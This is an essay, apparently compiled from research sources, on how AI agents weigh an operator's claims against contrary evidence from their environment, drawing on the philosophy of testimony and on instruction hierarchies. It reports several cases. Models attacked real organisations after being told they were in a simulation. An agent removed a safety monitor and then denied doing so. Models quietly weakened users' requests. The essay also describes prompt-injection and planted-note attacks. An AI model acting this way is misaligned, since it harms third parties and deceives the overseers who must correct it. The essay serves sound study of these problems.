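# How AI agents should weigh an operator's claims against contrary evidence from their environment

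## What operators tell agents and what agents can observe

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reading their results. Its operator, the person or organisation that deploys it, writes standing instructions that usually describe the agent's situation as well as its job, including which machine it runs on, what data the machine holds, and whether its actions can reach the outside world. Sometimes the description is wrong, and the agent finds signs of the mistake partway through the task. The agent must then decide how much weight to give the operator's word. This problem became pressing in July 2026, when the AI company Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models had broken into the systems of real organisations after it told them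 they were in a simulation without internet access.

Philosophers have long asked when a person may believe something merely because someone else said it, and what should happen to that belief when contrary evidence appears. But operators have authority over their agents, so a statement that informs an agent may also restrict or permit its actions.

### Where an agent's information comes from

An agent learns about its present situation from one long record of messages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes a format in which each message is labeled with its source, which can be OpenAI, the application's developer, the user, the model itself, or a tool. The developer is the operator, whose standing instructions are called the "system prompt" in many other products. The application, rather than the model, attaches the labels,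 so text on a web page does not get the operator's label merely because it is written as if it came from the operator.

When an agent uses a tool, it writes a message addressed to that tool. A program runs the request and adds the result to the record, and the model then runs again on the longer record. This repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn. An agent that queries a database therefore reads only the text a program returns, not the database itself.

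The labels also determine whose instructions take priority in a conflict, a ranking known as an instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's ranking, tool results have no authority, so an agent should ignore an instruction it finds in a file or on a web page unless someone with authority has told it to follow what is written there. This protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to steer an agent by planting text in material it will read. OpenAI replaced the 2025 edition of its Model Spec in October 2026, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

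Text that has no authority to instruct an agent can still give it evidence, as one of OpenAI's examples shows. A user asks the agent to carry out the security procedures on a company's internal wiki, but the page contains directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the agent to treat these odd directions as a sign that someone may have tampered with the page, and to ask the user for confirmation instead of obeying them. A ranking of instructions therefore doesn't determine how much a tool result should count against an operator's statement of fact.

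An agent interprets all this using background knowledge from training, such as what a live server's reply looks like and how programmers tend to fill a table with fake customers. That knowledge ends at a certain date. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the model took the year on the machines' clocks, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment.

An agent can't fully trust any of these sources. The operator wrote the instructions before the run began, possibly for a different deployment. Tool results are more recent, but they show only what the agent requested, and whoever controls the environment can fake them. Even the record of the agent's own earlier messages is weak evidence of what it said, because OpenAI lets developers insert "assistant" messages that the model never wrote.

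### Claim, constraint and permission

An operator's sentence can make a factual claim about the agent's situation, impose a constraint on what the agent may do, or grant permission for something the agent would otherwise not do. A single observation can prove a claim false, but it cannot remove a constraint, because a constraint is not a statement about the world. At most, the agent can learn that the reason for the constraint is gone.

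The sentence "you have no internet access" is worded only as a factual claim. If the agent sends a request to an outside address and gets an ordinary web page back, that refutes the claim, but it doesn't mean the agent may use the internet. Most operators who write this sentence expect the work to stay inside the machine and have chosen the task and the level of supervision on that assumption, so the open connection is no sign that they would welcome the agent using it.

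This reading depends on considering the purpose behind the words, as OpenAI asks its models to do when they interpret instructions. The company put more weight on this in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its announcement of the October 2026 edition. It wants models to understand people's intentions well enough to act sensibly in situations their instructions don't address. An agent with an unexpected internet connection is in such a situation.

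This inference can be wrong, though. An operator might write the same sentence only to save a coding agent from wasting time on downloads that would fail. If a colleague later opens the connection, nobody would mind the agent using it, and the agent would be mistaken to treat the old sentence as a prohibition. Since the wording is the same in both cases, the agent has to judge what the operator meant from the task. The presumption that the operator meant to set a limit is strong when the agent has orders to break into computers, and weaker when it is fixing the layout of a document.

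Operators can spare agents guesswork by stating explicitly which systems are off limits. The prompts in the incidents Anthropic disclosed included a statement that the model had no internet access, but no limits on where it could look for the hidden data it had to retrieve. Anthropic now thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompts had specified which systems were in and out of scope. Those limits would still have applied even though the statement about internet access was wrong.

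Telling an agent "This is a simulation" raises the opposite problem. The sentence grants no permission, but an agent that believes it loses its main reason for holding back. The agent can reason that it should not harm outsiders, that nothing in a simulation belongs to outsiders, and that nothing it does here can therefore harm them. The second step is the operator's claim, and the conclusion amounts to a very broad licence. An ordinary permission, such as "You may attack the machine at this address", names a target and implies that other machines are off limits, whereas "this is a simulation" covers whatever the agent manages to reach. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, the models reached real companies and mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

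OpenAI tries to stop models from treating a claim that a task is simulated as permission to ignore its side effects. In the 2025 edition of its rules, it tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if they are probably in a simulation or a test. That left some doubt about whether an operator's statement that "this is a simulation" counted as an explicit instruction. The 2026 wording, which Mowshowitz quotes, removes that doubt by applying the rule even when the task is described as a simulation. Mowshowitz finds it strange that the rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects must be just as real. The complaint is fair, particularly for security exercises, where breaking into the target is the task itself rather than a side effect.

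In a more extreme example from the 2025 edition, a system message, which outranks anything an operator can write, says the model is in a special "safety testing mode" and should ignore every safety policy. Despite this express permission, OpenAI wants the model to refuse the harmful request that follows, because some of OpenAI's rules can't be overridden by any message.

An agent can also get the facts right and still misjudge what it is allowed to do. In a later assessment of the same incidents, Anthropic described a model that correctly recognised its target as a real company but attacked it anyway, because it assumed that a company it could reach from the exercise must be part of it.

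### Testimony and defeaters

An agent that believes an operator's claim is relying on testimony, meaning that it believes something because someone else said so. People rely on testimony for most of what they know about places they have never visited and events they did not see. Philosophers disagree about what entitles them to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest ultimately on testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated "defeaters", meaning no unrebutted information that makes the speaker's statement unlikely to be true. Non-reductionists drop the demand for positive reasons but keep the condition about defeaters.

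An agent would struggle to meet the reductionist standard. It usually first encounters its operator in the system prompt, with no track record to consult. Its sense of how often people describe their own computer systems correctly comes from training, largely on text that other people wrote. But both camps agree that a good enough defeater removes a hearer's entitlement to believe a speaker, however the hearer came to have it.

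The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. Suppose someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. If Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that some are not, his report is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If Simon, who is very reliable, then warns that Herbert is incompetent, his warning removes the reason for taking Herbert's word. It gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert may have been right by accident.

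Both kinds of defeater are easy to find in an agent's work. If an operator writes that the agent has no internet access, and the agent then retrieves today's news from an outside site, the retrieval is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater would be a note in the machine's configuration history showing that someone moved the machine to a different network a week after the operator wrote the prompt. The new network may be just as closed, but the operator was describing the old one, so the claim is no longer much of a reason to believe anything about the new one.

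Undercutting often comes from learning where a speaker got the information. McGrath's *Undercutting Defeat* describes a news report that turns out to rest entirely on one anonymous source with personal interests at stake. Operators also pass on second-hand information. Anthropic's statement that its models had no internet access came from a misunderstanding with the outside firm that had built the tests. An agent with some sign that an outside firm had built them would have had reason to trust the statement less, even before making any network requests.

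When an observation rebuts an operator's claim, each is a reason to doubt the other, as Pollock points out. In his example, someone in a windowless room hears one reliable person report rain and another report none. Pollock advises a listener with no other evidence to form no belief about the weather. An agent can follow that advice about the facts and still not know what to do, because it must either carry out the next step or not. When an observation undercuts the operator's claim instead, the claim gives the agent no reason to doubt the observation. The agent is left with whatever it would have believed if the operator had said nothing.

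Defeat also comes in degrees, and defeaters can themselves be defeated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives an example that is relevant to simulations. Someone hears a patter on the window and sees drops on the glass, which would normally be good reason to believe that it is raining. But they learned just beforehand that the neighbour is spraying the house with a hose, so the patter and the drops don't give them good reason to believe it.

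Telling an agent "This is a simulation" weakens much of the evidence that could later show the claim to be false. A realistic login page is ordinarily a sign of a real company, but it is a much weaker sign if the agent has reason to think a test designer built the page to look realistic. Anthropic made this point in defense of its models, saying that such exercises often include lifelike details, so a lifelike target is not clear proof that the exercise has ended. Evidence that a simulation would be unlikely to produce remains strong, and an agent has to judge how much a designer would plausibly have bothered to fake.

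### The staging database

In a more everyday case, an operator tells an agent that a database is a staging copy, a duplicate of a live system on which engineers test changes before customers see them. The operator says it contains dummy data and asks the agent to delete all order records more than ninety days old. While the agent counts the records, new orders arrive every few seconds. They have different surnames, complete postal addresses, and payment references that look like those of a real bank.

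The operator claims that the data are dummies and orders the agent to delete them, which also gives it permission to do so. The claim explains why the operator felt safe giving that permission. If the claim is false, the agent still has permission as worded, but the operator gave it by mistake.

The incoming orders are evidence that the operator's claim is false, but they are not conclusive. Engineers sometimes replay recorded traffic through a staging copy to test it under load, or feed it continuously from the live system. In either case, the agent would see the same stream of orders, and deleting old records from the copy would harm no one. But the connection settings might instead point to the live database by mistake, in which case the deletion would erase real customers' order histories.

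In an undercutting version of the case, the agent sees no orders but finds that the operator's message lists eight tables while the database has twelve, and that someone edited the connection settings after the operator wrote the message. Together, these discoveries suggest that the operator may have been describing a different database, though neither suggests that the customers are real.

### Two directions of conflict

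The incoming orders suggest more danger than the operator described, but evidence can also suggest less. Suppose the operator says that the database is live and forbids the agent to delete anything without approval. The agent finds that every customer is named "Test User" and has the same address, and that the last order came in six months ago. The constraint now looks pointless. But if the agent relies on this evidence and deletes records without approval, it does something the operator prohibited, whereas an agent that stops when it sees real orders only does less than the operator asked.

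An agent that mistakes dummy orders for real ones leaves some useless records in place until somebody corrects the mistake, whereas mistaking real records for dummies may lead it to destroy them. The difference is less clear in some tasks, since an agent can also do damage by halting halfway through moving a company's data to a new system.

A single observation may even make an agent more careful in one respect and less careful in another. When an agent that supposedly has no internet access finds an open connection, it learns that its actions could affect real people, which is a reason for more care. But it has also found a route it did not expect, and if it has no other way left to finish the task, it may take the connection as a sign that the limit no longer applies.

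There are four main views of what an agent should do when the operator's claims conflict with its own observations. The deferring view is that the agent should act on the operator's description until the operator corrects it, since the operator generally knows more about the deployment and is responsible for the result. The evidence view is that the agent should weigh the operator's claims together with everything it has observed and act on the most accurate belief it can reach, whether that makes it more or less cautious. Under a one-way rule, contrary evidence can make the agent more cautious but can never justify doing something the operator has not allowed. The consulting view is that the agent should stop before any step it cannot undo, report the discrepancy and wait for an answer.

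## The case for deferring to the operator

People often sensibly defer to someone who knows a situation better than they do. If a ward manager tells a new hospital porter that an alarm is tested every morning, the porter doesn't evacuate the patients when it rings. The porter may mention the alarm later, and a deferring agent may likewise report what it saw, but it doesn't act on its own theory of what is going on.

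### Trust as the starting point

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that trust in other people's word comes before any evidence that they deserve it. He thought that human nature includes a tendency to speak the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others say, which he called the principle of credulity. His evidence was that small children believe nearly everything they are told and become more selective with experience. If people learned to trust speakers by checking their statements, trust would start out weak and grow with experience.

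C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) adds an argument for trusting reports that doesn't rest on psychology. Coady rejected David Hume's view that people trust reports because experience shows that reports usually match the facts. One person's experience can't show this, because nobody has personally checked more than a tiny share of the reports they rely on. If the experience belongs to humanity as a whole, each person knows of it only through other people's reports, so the justification already assumes that reports can be trusted. Coady also argued that if a community's reports had no regular connection with the facts, nobody could learn what its words meant, so it couldn't have a language to report in.

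An agent that wants to check its operator's claims against the environment faces something like Coady's circle, because it relies on the operator to interpret much of what the environment returns. In OpenAI's message format, for example, a system or developer message lists the agent's tools and documents what each does. If a monitoring tool returns a figure, the agent knows that the figure describes live traffic rather than last month's because the operator wrote that in the documentation.

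Tyler Burge argues in "Content Preservation" (1993) that people are entitled to accept what they understand someone to be presenting as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He compares testimony with memory. Someone working through a long proof relies on remembering the earlier steps, but doesn't add "my memory is reliable" as a further premise. Burge thinks testimony can pass a result from one person to another in the same way, because an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and a rational source is normally a guide to the truth. On this account, an agent doesn't need to know its operator's track record before believing the system prompt.

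However, default trust is not enough to support the deferring view. Reid, Coady and Burge all accept that contrary evidence can cancel the default, and Burge builds the exception into his principle. Their arguments entitle an agent to believe its operator at the outset and to ignore a vague feeling that something is odd, but they don't establish what it should do once the contrary evidence is serious. Default trust also extends to other speakers. Much of what an agent finds in its environment is somebody's statement, such as a colleague's note in a configuration file or a company's description of itself on its website. If intelligible statements deserve trust by default, these do too, so the deferring view needs a further reason to give the operator's word more weight.

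### Letting an authority's word replace one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a reason of this kind in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose two people can't settle a dispute and take it to an arbitrator, who considers the arguments on each side and gives a ruling. If the two then weigh the old arguments again, with the ruling as one more consideration, they count those arguments twice and lose the benefit of having an arbitrator. Raz concluded that an authority's directive pre-empts the reasons it was based on, meaning that it replaces them rather than being weighed alongside them.

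In Raz's terms, a directive gives its subject what Craig, in *Raz and His Critics*, describes as a "protected" reason. This combines an ordinary reason to do something with an exclusionary reason, which is a second-order reason to leave certain other considerations out of the decision. The New Statesman (2022) credits Raz with showing why people may sometimes have good reason not to act on the balance of reasons as it appears to them, even though this sounds irrational at first. For example, a tired driver who resolved beforehand to stop at midnight has such a reason, because by then the driver's own sense of being fit to continue can't be trusted.

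Raz thought that only some claims to authority succeed. On his account, an authority is normally justified when its subjects will comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to work things out for themselves. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extends the argument to belief. She argues that if I judge conscientiously that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what another person believes than by working it out myself, then that person's belief should replace my own reasons on the question. Her version is the one that matters for operator claims, because they are statements of fact.

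Suppose, for illustration, that operators describe the network correctly in 95 of 100 deployments, that an agent judging only by its own observations would be right in 80, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in 23 deployments, and the operator will be right in 19 of those and the agent in four. An agent that always follows its own view gets 80 cases right, while one that always defers gets 95. An agent that gives the operator's word strong but not decisive weight does better than one that always defers only if it is right in more than half of the cases where it overrules the operator, so it has to be selective about which of the 23 disagreements it acts on.

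An agent that could pick out exactly those four cases would be right 99 times, which is better than deferring. So the argument for complete deference depends on the agent being unable to tell its good objections from its bad ones. That is plausible for many operator claims. An agent looking at realistic customer records has little evidence about whether they are real, and its confidence may only reflect how well someone faked them. It is much less plausible when the agent has just loaded today's news on a machine that supposedly has no internet connection.

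Raz also limits pre-emption. A directive excludes only some reasons, chiefly those that the authority was supposed to take into account. In the staging-database case, an engineer who set up a replay of recorded orders knows that new orders will appear every few seconds. An agent that treats those orders as fresh evidence against the engineer's claim is reopening a question that the engineer has already considered. But if someone moved the machine to another network after the operator wrote the prompt, the operator can't have taken the move into account, and Raz's argument doesn't require the agent to disregard it.

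An agent therefore has to work out what the operator considered, which requires understanding why the operator made the claim. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry raised a similar difficulty for Raz in *Second-Order Reasons* (1989). He argued that people in institutions commonly rely on second-order reasons that do not stop them from thinking about the underlying considerations, and that using such reasons requires at least some familiarity with those considerations, often a great deal. If he is right, an agent can't defer well without thinking about the operator's grounds.

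### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Raz also considered whether a directive binds when the authority has made a mistake, and he distinguished clear mistakes, which are easy to see, from great mistakes, which are large. His example is a sum of about thirty numbers. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the answer is a whole number, the answer is clearly wrong, though perhaps only by a fraction. Another answer might be wrong by thousands, and nobody would know without redoing the addition.

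Raz took no position on whether clear mistakes release people from a directive. But he pointed out that an exception for clear mistakes would still let authority do its job, because people can spot such mistakes without going back over the reasoning. An exception for great mistakes would stop authority from doing its job, because people would have to redo the reasoning in every case, even when the authority was right, to find out whether it had made a great mistake.

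A false claim in a system prompt can be a clear mistake or a serious one. "You have no internet access" is clearly wrong if the agent requests an outside page and receives one that nobody could have stored in advance. The agent can see this without reconstructing anyone's reasoning. If "This is a simulation" is false, the mistake may be very serious, since real organisations can suffer for it. But to detect it, the agent must estimate how much trouble a test designer would have taken over lifelike details, and deference is meant to avoid that kind of laborious checking. The same applies to the claim that the staging database holds dummy data. If the operator lists eight tables and the agent finds twelve, the mistake is clear but possibly trivial.

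The best version of the deferring view therefore makes an exception for clear mistakes. It would have an agent stop believing that it is offline once it has plainly been online. This exception can also affect how far the agent trusts the operator's other claims, because operators often make several together. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, one source had told the models both that they were in a simulation and that they had no internet access. An agent that finds the second claim clearly false has a reason to trust the first one less, even if it could never have refuted it directly, because the source evidently did not know how the machine was set up.

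The exception lets an agent stop deferring when the operator's error is obvious, however minor, but requires it to defer when the error is hard to see, even if the result would be disastrous. A defender can answer that nobody can act on a mistake they can't detect, but an agent often strongly suspects a mistake without having proof. For someone whose records are about to disappear, the size of the mistake matters far more than how clear it is. The operator also can't always speak for that person. Two people who go to an arbitrator have both agreed to accept the ruling, but a company outside the exercise hasn't agreed to accept the operator's judgment.

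### How models came to rank their instructions

AI developers arrived at a form of deference for practical rather than philosophical reasons. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Eric Wallace and colleagues (2024) compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program in "kernel mode", with full access to the machine. The models of the time had no settled way to give an operator's instructions precedence over a stranger's, so text on a web page could redirect a model as effectively as its owner could. Operating systems had addressed the same weakness by giving programs different privileges. Wallace and colleagues proposed doing the same with messages, ranking the system message above the user's and both above third-party content such as search results.

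The researchers taught the ranking with two types of synthetic examples. In the first, lower-ranked instructions were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and the model was to follow them all. The researchers took a request with several parts, such as writing a poem in Spanish of a certain length, spread the parts over messages of different rank, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. In the second, a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They treated any instruction embedded in search results or other tool outputs as hostile. For these cases, they planted instructions in the text and used the answer to the clean version as the training target.

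They applied this training to GPT-3.5, by then an old OpenAI model. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the approach to five levels, calls it the first attempt to solve the problem through training. The method has since become common. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a paper on attacks that make untrusted text look privileged, AI companies train models to respect the ranking because written rules in a prompt can't guarantee protection against hostile text. The paper adds that ordinary training data accidentally strengthen this habit, because most recorded conversations show models obeying their system prompts.

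### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI kept this structure when it reorganised its rules in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The ranking now appears in a section on faithfulness to human intent, the first of the five values OpenAI used to organise the document.

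"Root" rules rank highest and come only from the Model Spec itself. In the 2025 edition, they are followed by system-level rules from OpenAI, then developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines that context alone can override. Tool outputs ranked last, and presumably still do, since Mowshowitz found little change in the ranking.

Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, people can implicitly give authority to a tool result. For example, a user who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally wants it to follow the project's instruction files. The agent should consider how much control the user probably has over the text. An instruction file in the project directory deserves more trust than a stray file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. If an instruction in a tool result might be intended but following it could cause serious side effects, the agent should ask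 first.

The 2025 edition also allows for operators' mistakes. An instruction doesn't apply if the model suspects it is mistaken, and where a message may contain a mistake, the model should lean towards asking for confirmation before any potentially harmful step. A suspicion is therefore enough for the model to depart from pure deference. Operators get even less deference on simulations, because the rule about treating side effects as real is now at root level, as the text Mowshowitz quotes shows.

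OpenAI does share the suspicion that advocates of deference have of models that act on private conclusions. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new edition, it warns that a model that decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The model should raise what the person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. OpenAI applies this to developers' instructions as well as users'. OpenAI's earlier *our approach to the model spec* argued more broadly that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own idea of what is good for society, it would end up judging moral questions for everyone. This argument applies only partly to factual questions, such as whether a cable is plugged in, because people can't reasonably disagree about those the way they can about what is good for society.

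These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company admits that the models do not yet fully follow them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Constantin also notes that a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### What the operator knows and who can write to the environment

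The practical case for deference starts with the fact that an operator can know things the agent can't see. An operator can know who owns the machines, what stands between them and the public internet, whether the traffic is recorded, and what a client has agreed to in a contract. This information may not appear in any file the agent can open. The agent also usually has no memory of last week's run, when the same strange orders appeared and turned out to be harmless. Many things that look like signs of error from inside a task have an explanation that nobody thought to write down.

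Strangers can write to much of an agent's environment. They may be able to edit a public page, send an email to an inbox that the agent reads, or comment on a software project, but in a well-built application they can't write to the system prompt. An agent that lets evidence from its environment override its operator's claims gives some of these strangers influence over what it believes about its own situation. A single false note about which database is the test copy may be enough to mislead it.

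Deference also makes errors easier to find and correct. If agents act on the operator's description and it is wrong, they make the same mistake in every run, and correcting the description fixes them all. If each agent acts on its own reconstruction, the operator may not learn that the agent disagreed. Models already depart from their instructions without telling anyone. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had negotiated, and counted how often they weakened or changed the user's request without flagging it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the model admitted in about three-quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgment.

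AlShikh's figures show that a model can replace a person's judgment with its own and hand over the work without saying so. They don't measure how often an agent quietly rejects what an operator tells it about a network, because the tasks involved requests rather than factual claims. The finding counts against silent departures in particular, since an agent that openly reported a disagreement would avoid most of the problem without having to believe the operator.

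### Whom to obey and whom to believe

The chief objection to basing deference on an instruction hierarchy is that ranking instructions doesn't determine whom the agent should believe. An operator can forbid an agent to use the internet just by saying so, but telling the agent that its machine is disconnected doesn't make it true.

In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks whether a basketball team won its game the night before, and the model searches the web. One result contains a planted order to email the user's conversation to an attacker, and another reports the score. The model should ignore the order and pass on the score. Both texts come from the lowest rank, so the model should obey neither, but it is right to believe the score. Most useful work also requires an agent to believe text that it should not obey. An operator who tells an agent to read the error logs and find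 the fault wants it to believe the logs, even when they contradict the operator's guess about the cause.

Training may still blur the distinction. According to *When Context Gets Root*, models that have learned the hierarchy trust system and user instructions more and tool output less, and give more influence to whatever appears under a privileged label. If this habit extends to facts, agents may believe their operators' descriptions too readily without anyone having decided that they should. That would help explain deferential behaviour without justifying it.

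A better reply is that a factual claim can often have the same effect on an agent as an order. Suppose an agent ignores instructions in files, so an attacker can't tell it to delete a table. The attacker can instead leave a note stating that the table contains duplicates which the owner has already approved for deletion. If the agent has a general instruction to clear out duplicates, believing the note has the same result as obeying the attacker. A hierarchy that covered orders but not factual claims would stop only careless attackers. To serve its purpose, it must also cover whose factual claims may change what the agent does, and the operator is the natural first choice.

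This reply succeeds against a planted note that would give an agent more freedom than its operator allowed. It is weaker when the evidence suggests danger. A stranger could plant false signs of danger to make an agent abandon honest work, which can do harm, but the stranger wouldn't gain use of the agent's powers. Also, not all evidence from the environment consists of statements that a stranger might have written. If an agent on a supposedly sealed machine receives a page of today's news from an outside address, the page is evidence against the operator's claim even if a stranger forged it, because the stranger could only have delivered it that day if the machine was open to the outside.

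## The case for following the evidence

On the evidence view, an agent should believe an operator's statement only to the extent that statements of that kind tend to be true. The operator's authority to give orders is not an additional reason to believe it.

### Why reports deserve belief

If trust in testimony rests on experience, as Hume held in *Of Miracles*, it comes in degrees. It falls when witnesses contradict one another, have a stake in what they claim, or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently. It also falls when the event itself is unusual, because experience of the world then counts against the report while experience of the witness supports it. We believe the side with the stronger evidence, but the evidence on the other side reduces our confidence.

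For the most extreme reports, Hume advised comparing the chance that the witness is lying or mistaken with the chance that the event happened, and rejecting the less likely possibility. Most operator claims are too ordinary to need this test. An operator who says a database is for staging is usually believable, because staging databases are common and engineers generally know which database is which. The test matters more when a claim can be true only if someone went to extraordinary trouble. Suppose an operator tells an agent that it is in a simulation, but the agent finds a company with a thousand web pages, years of correspondence and customers who answer their email. It is more likely that the operator is misinformed than that someone invented all of that for a test.

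Hume's own example of an Indian prince shows how this reasoning can go wrong. The prince refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned soundly, because nothing in his experience resembled frost, but the accounts were true. An agent whose knowledge stops at a certain date can easily make the same mistake. The model that took the year 2026 on the machines' clocks as proof of staging was relying on knowledge that stopped before then.

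Coady objected to Hume that nobody can check testimony in general without relying on more testimony. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, accepts this but argues that a hearer only needs grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular subject, and that such grounds are often available. Likewise, an agent doesn't have to settle whether people in general tell the truth before asking whether its operator is likely to know how the network is wired.

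Fricker splits trustworthiness into sincerity and competence. A hearer may presume that a speaker is sincere, so long as the hearer stays alert for signs of insincerity. The hearer may presume competence only on subjects about which people are nearly always right, such as their own name, where they work, or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, the hearer needs to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances. Fricker asks the hearer to pay constant attention, so as to notice any sign that the speaker is untrustworthy, but not to vet the speaker as a security service would.

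An operator is nearly always right about the company's name and the task's purpose. An operator can more easily be wrong about whether a machine can reach the internet, because that depends on firewall rules and on changes other people may have made since, and the operator may never have tested it. By Fricker's standard, an agent should want some sign that the operator was in a position to know before it relies heavily on this second kind of claim.

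Her account of sincerity applies less well to AI agents. It relies on tone of voice and manner, which a system prompt lacks and which people are poor at using to detect lies. An operator running a safety test may deliberately state something false in the same words an honest operator would use. An agent is better able to catch honest mistakes, because it can check the operator's claim against the machine it is working on.

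The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that whether people can learn from testimony depends on the reliability of the statement, not on whether the speaker believes it. In *Learning from Words* (2008), she describes a teacher who rejects the theory of evolution but teaches it accurately because the job requires it. The pupils gain knowledge even though their teacher doesn't believe what she tells them. This applies to system prompts because operators often assemble them from templates. Someone may have written "This is a simulation" for an earlier series of tests and pasted it into a new prompt without forming any belief about the present machine. The agent should then ask how often statements reused in this way are true, since it has little to gain from asking how honest or clever its operator is.

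### Advice instead of authority

Lackey has also attacked the idea, which Zagzebski adapted from Raz, that an authority's belief should replace a hearer's own reasons. Her *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) focuses on experts who abuse the trust placed in them. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* describes one of Lackey's cases, in which a doctor sexually assaults patients and tells them that the procedure is standard. If the doctor's word replaces whatever a patient has noticed for herself, she is rationally required to believe him. Lackey concludes that an expert's opinion is one more piece of evidence, to be weighed with everything else the hearer knows. *Expertise and Authority* (2019), which argues against her, calls this the Advisor View.

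Hexsel defends a limited form of pre-emption. In his view, a patient who has already seen her doctor behave improperly has reason to doubt that the doctor's words express his real opinion, so she has no expert belief to adopt. Hexsel also rejects Lackey's suggestion that people could follow experts except when they are sure the expert is wrong. Laypeople are often sure but mistaken, and sometimes they are sure because they know so little. This objection also applies to proposals that agents act on their own confidence.

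But his version of pre-emption gives operators little protection. It applies only when the hearer has good reason to think the expert is better at both gathering and assessing the evidence, and an agent working inside a machine is often better placed than its operator to gather evidence about that machine. Like Raz's version, it also lets the hearer use any evidence the authority seems to have ignored.

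In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) describes complete deference as treating an adviser as a guru, which means believing what the adviser would believe if given your extra evidence. An agent that sees new orders arrive in a supposed staging database can consider how its operator would react to the same screen. An engineer who had set up a replay of recorded traffic would not be concerned, but one who thought the copy was idle would tell the agent to stop at once. So even an agent that defers entirely to its operator's judgment has to take the new orders into account.

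### The staging database in numbers

Bayes' rule gives an exact method for combining a report with observations. In its simplest form, it uses odds:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose the operator says the database is a staging copy, and the agent, before looking, gives that claim a 98% chance of being true. The odds that the database is live are then 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.

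The agent makes three observations. New orders keep arriving, which is ten times more probable if the database is live. The customers have varied surnames and complete addresses, which is 20 times more probable. The payment references look like those of a real bank, which is five times more probable. These figures are invented, but not unreasonable. If the observations are independent, the ratios multiply to 1,000 and the odds that the database is live become 1,000 to 49. Although none of the observations is decisive alone, together they raise the probability that the database is live from 2% to about 95%.

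But the three signs may not be independent. If the orders are a replay of recorded traffic, the realistic names and bank references come with them, and the agent would see all three signs in a harmless copy. Once the agent has taken the stream of orders into account, the other two signs add no further evidence. The odds that the database is live are then only 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%.

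Some streaming staging copies may be fed by replay and others by a program that makes up orders. The answer depends heavily on the proportion of each.

| Share of streaming staging copies that use replayed orders | Probability that the database is live |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| One in ten | 65% |
| Half | 29% |
| All | 17% |

An agent that judges its suspicions by how many reasons it can list will tend to end up near the top of this table. It should ask whether one innocent cause would produce all of those reasons, and then look for evidence which that cause would not produce. Here the obvious place to look is the connection settings, which the agent can read without changing anything. If they name the live server, and this is 100 times more likely when the database really is live, the probability that it is live rises from 17% back to 95%.

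Fricker points out another possible error in this calculation. When a trustworthy speaker says something that conflicts with other evidence, the hearer should start from how trustworthy the speaker was before making the claim, without lowering that figure because the claim sounds incredible. Suppose the agent sees the orders, decides that an operator who could miss them deserves only 80% confidence, and then applies the ratio of ten. It arrives at a 71% chance that the operator is wrong, instead of 17%, because it has counted the orders twice.

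Undercutting evidence, such as the operator listing eight tables when the database has twelve, should instead change the agent's starting probability. If the agent then disregards the operator's word and starts from a 70% chance that the database is a staging copy, the stream of orders alone makes it 81% likely that the database is live.

When the contrary evidence is weak, the evidence view and the deferring view recommend the same conduct. An observation only twice as probable if the database is live lowers the agent's confidence in the operator's claim from 98% to 96%, which would rarely change what the agent does. The two views may recommend different conduct when the chance that the database is live is 17%. The operator's claim is still probably true, but an agent might reasonably refuse to delete anything, depending on how harmful a mistake would be.

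### Why a perfect replica explains everything

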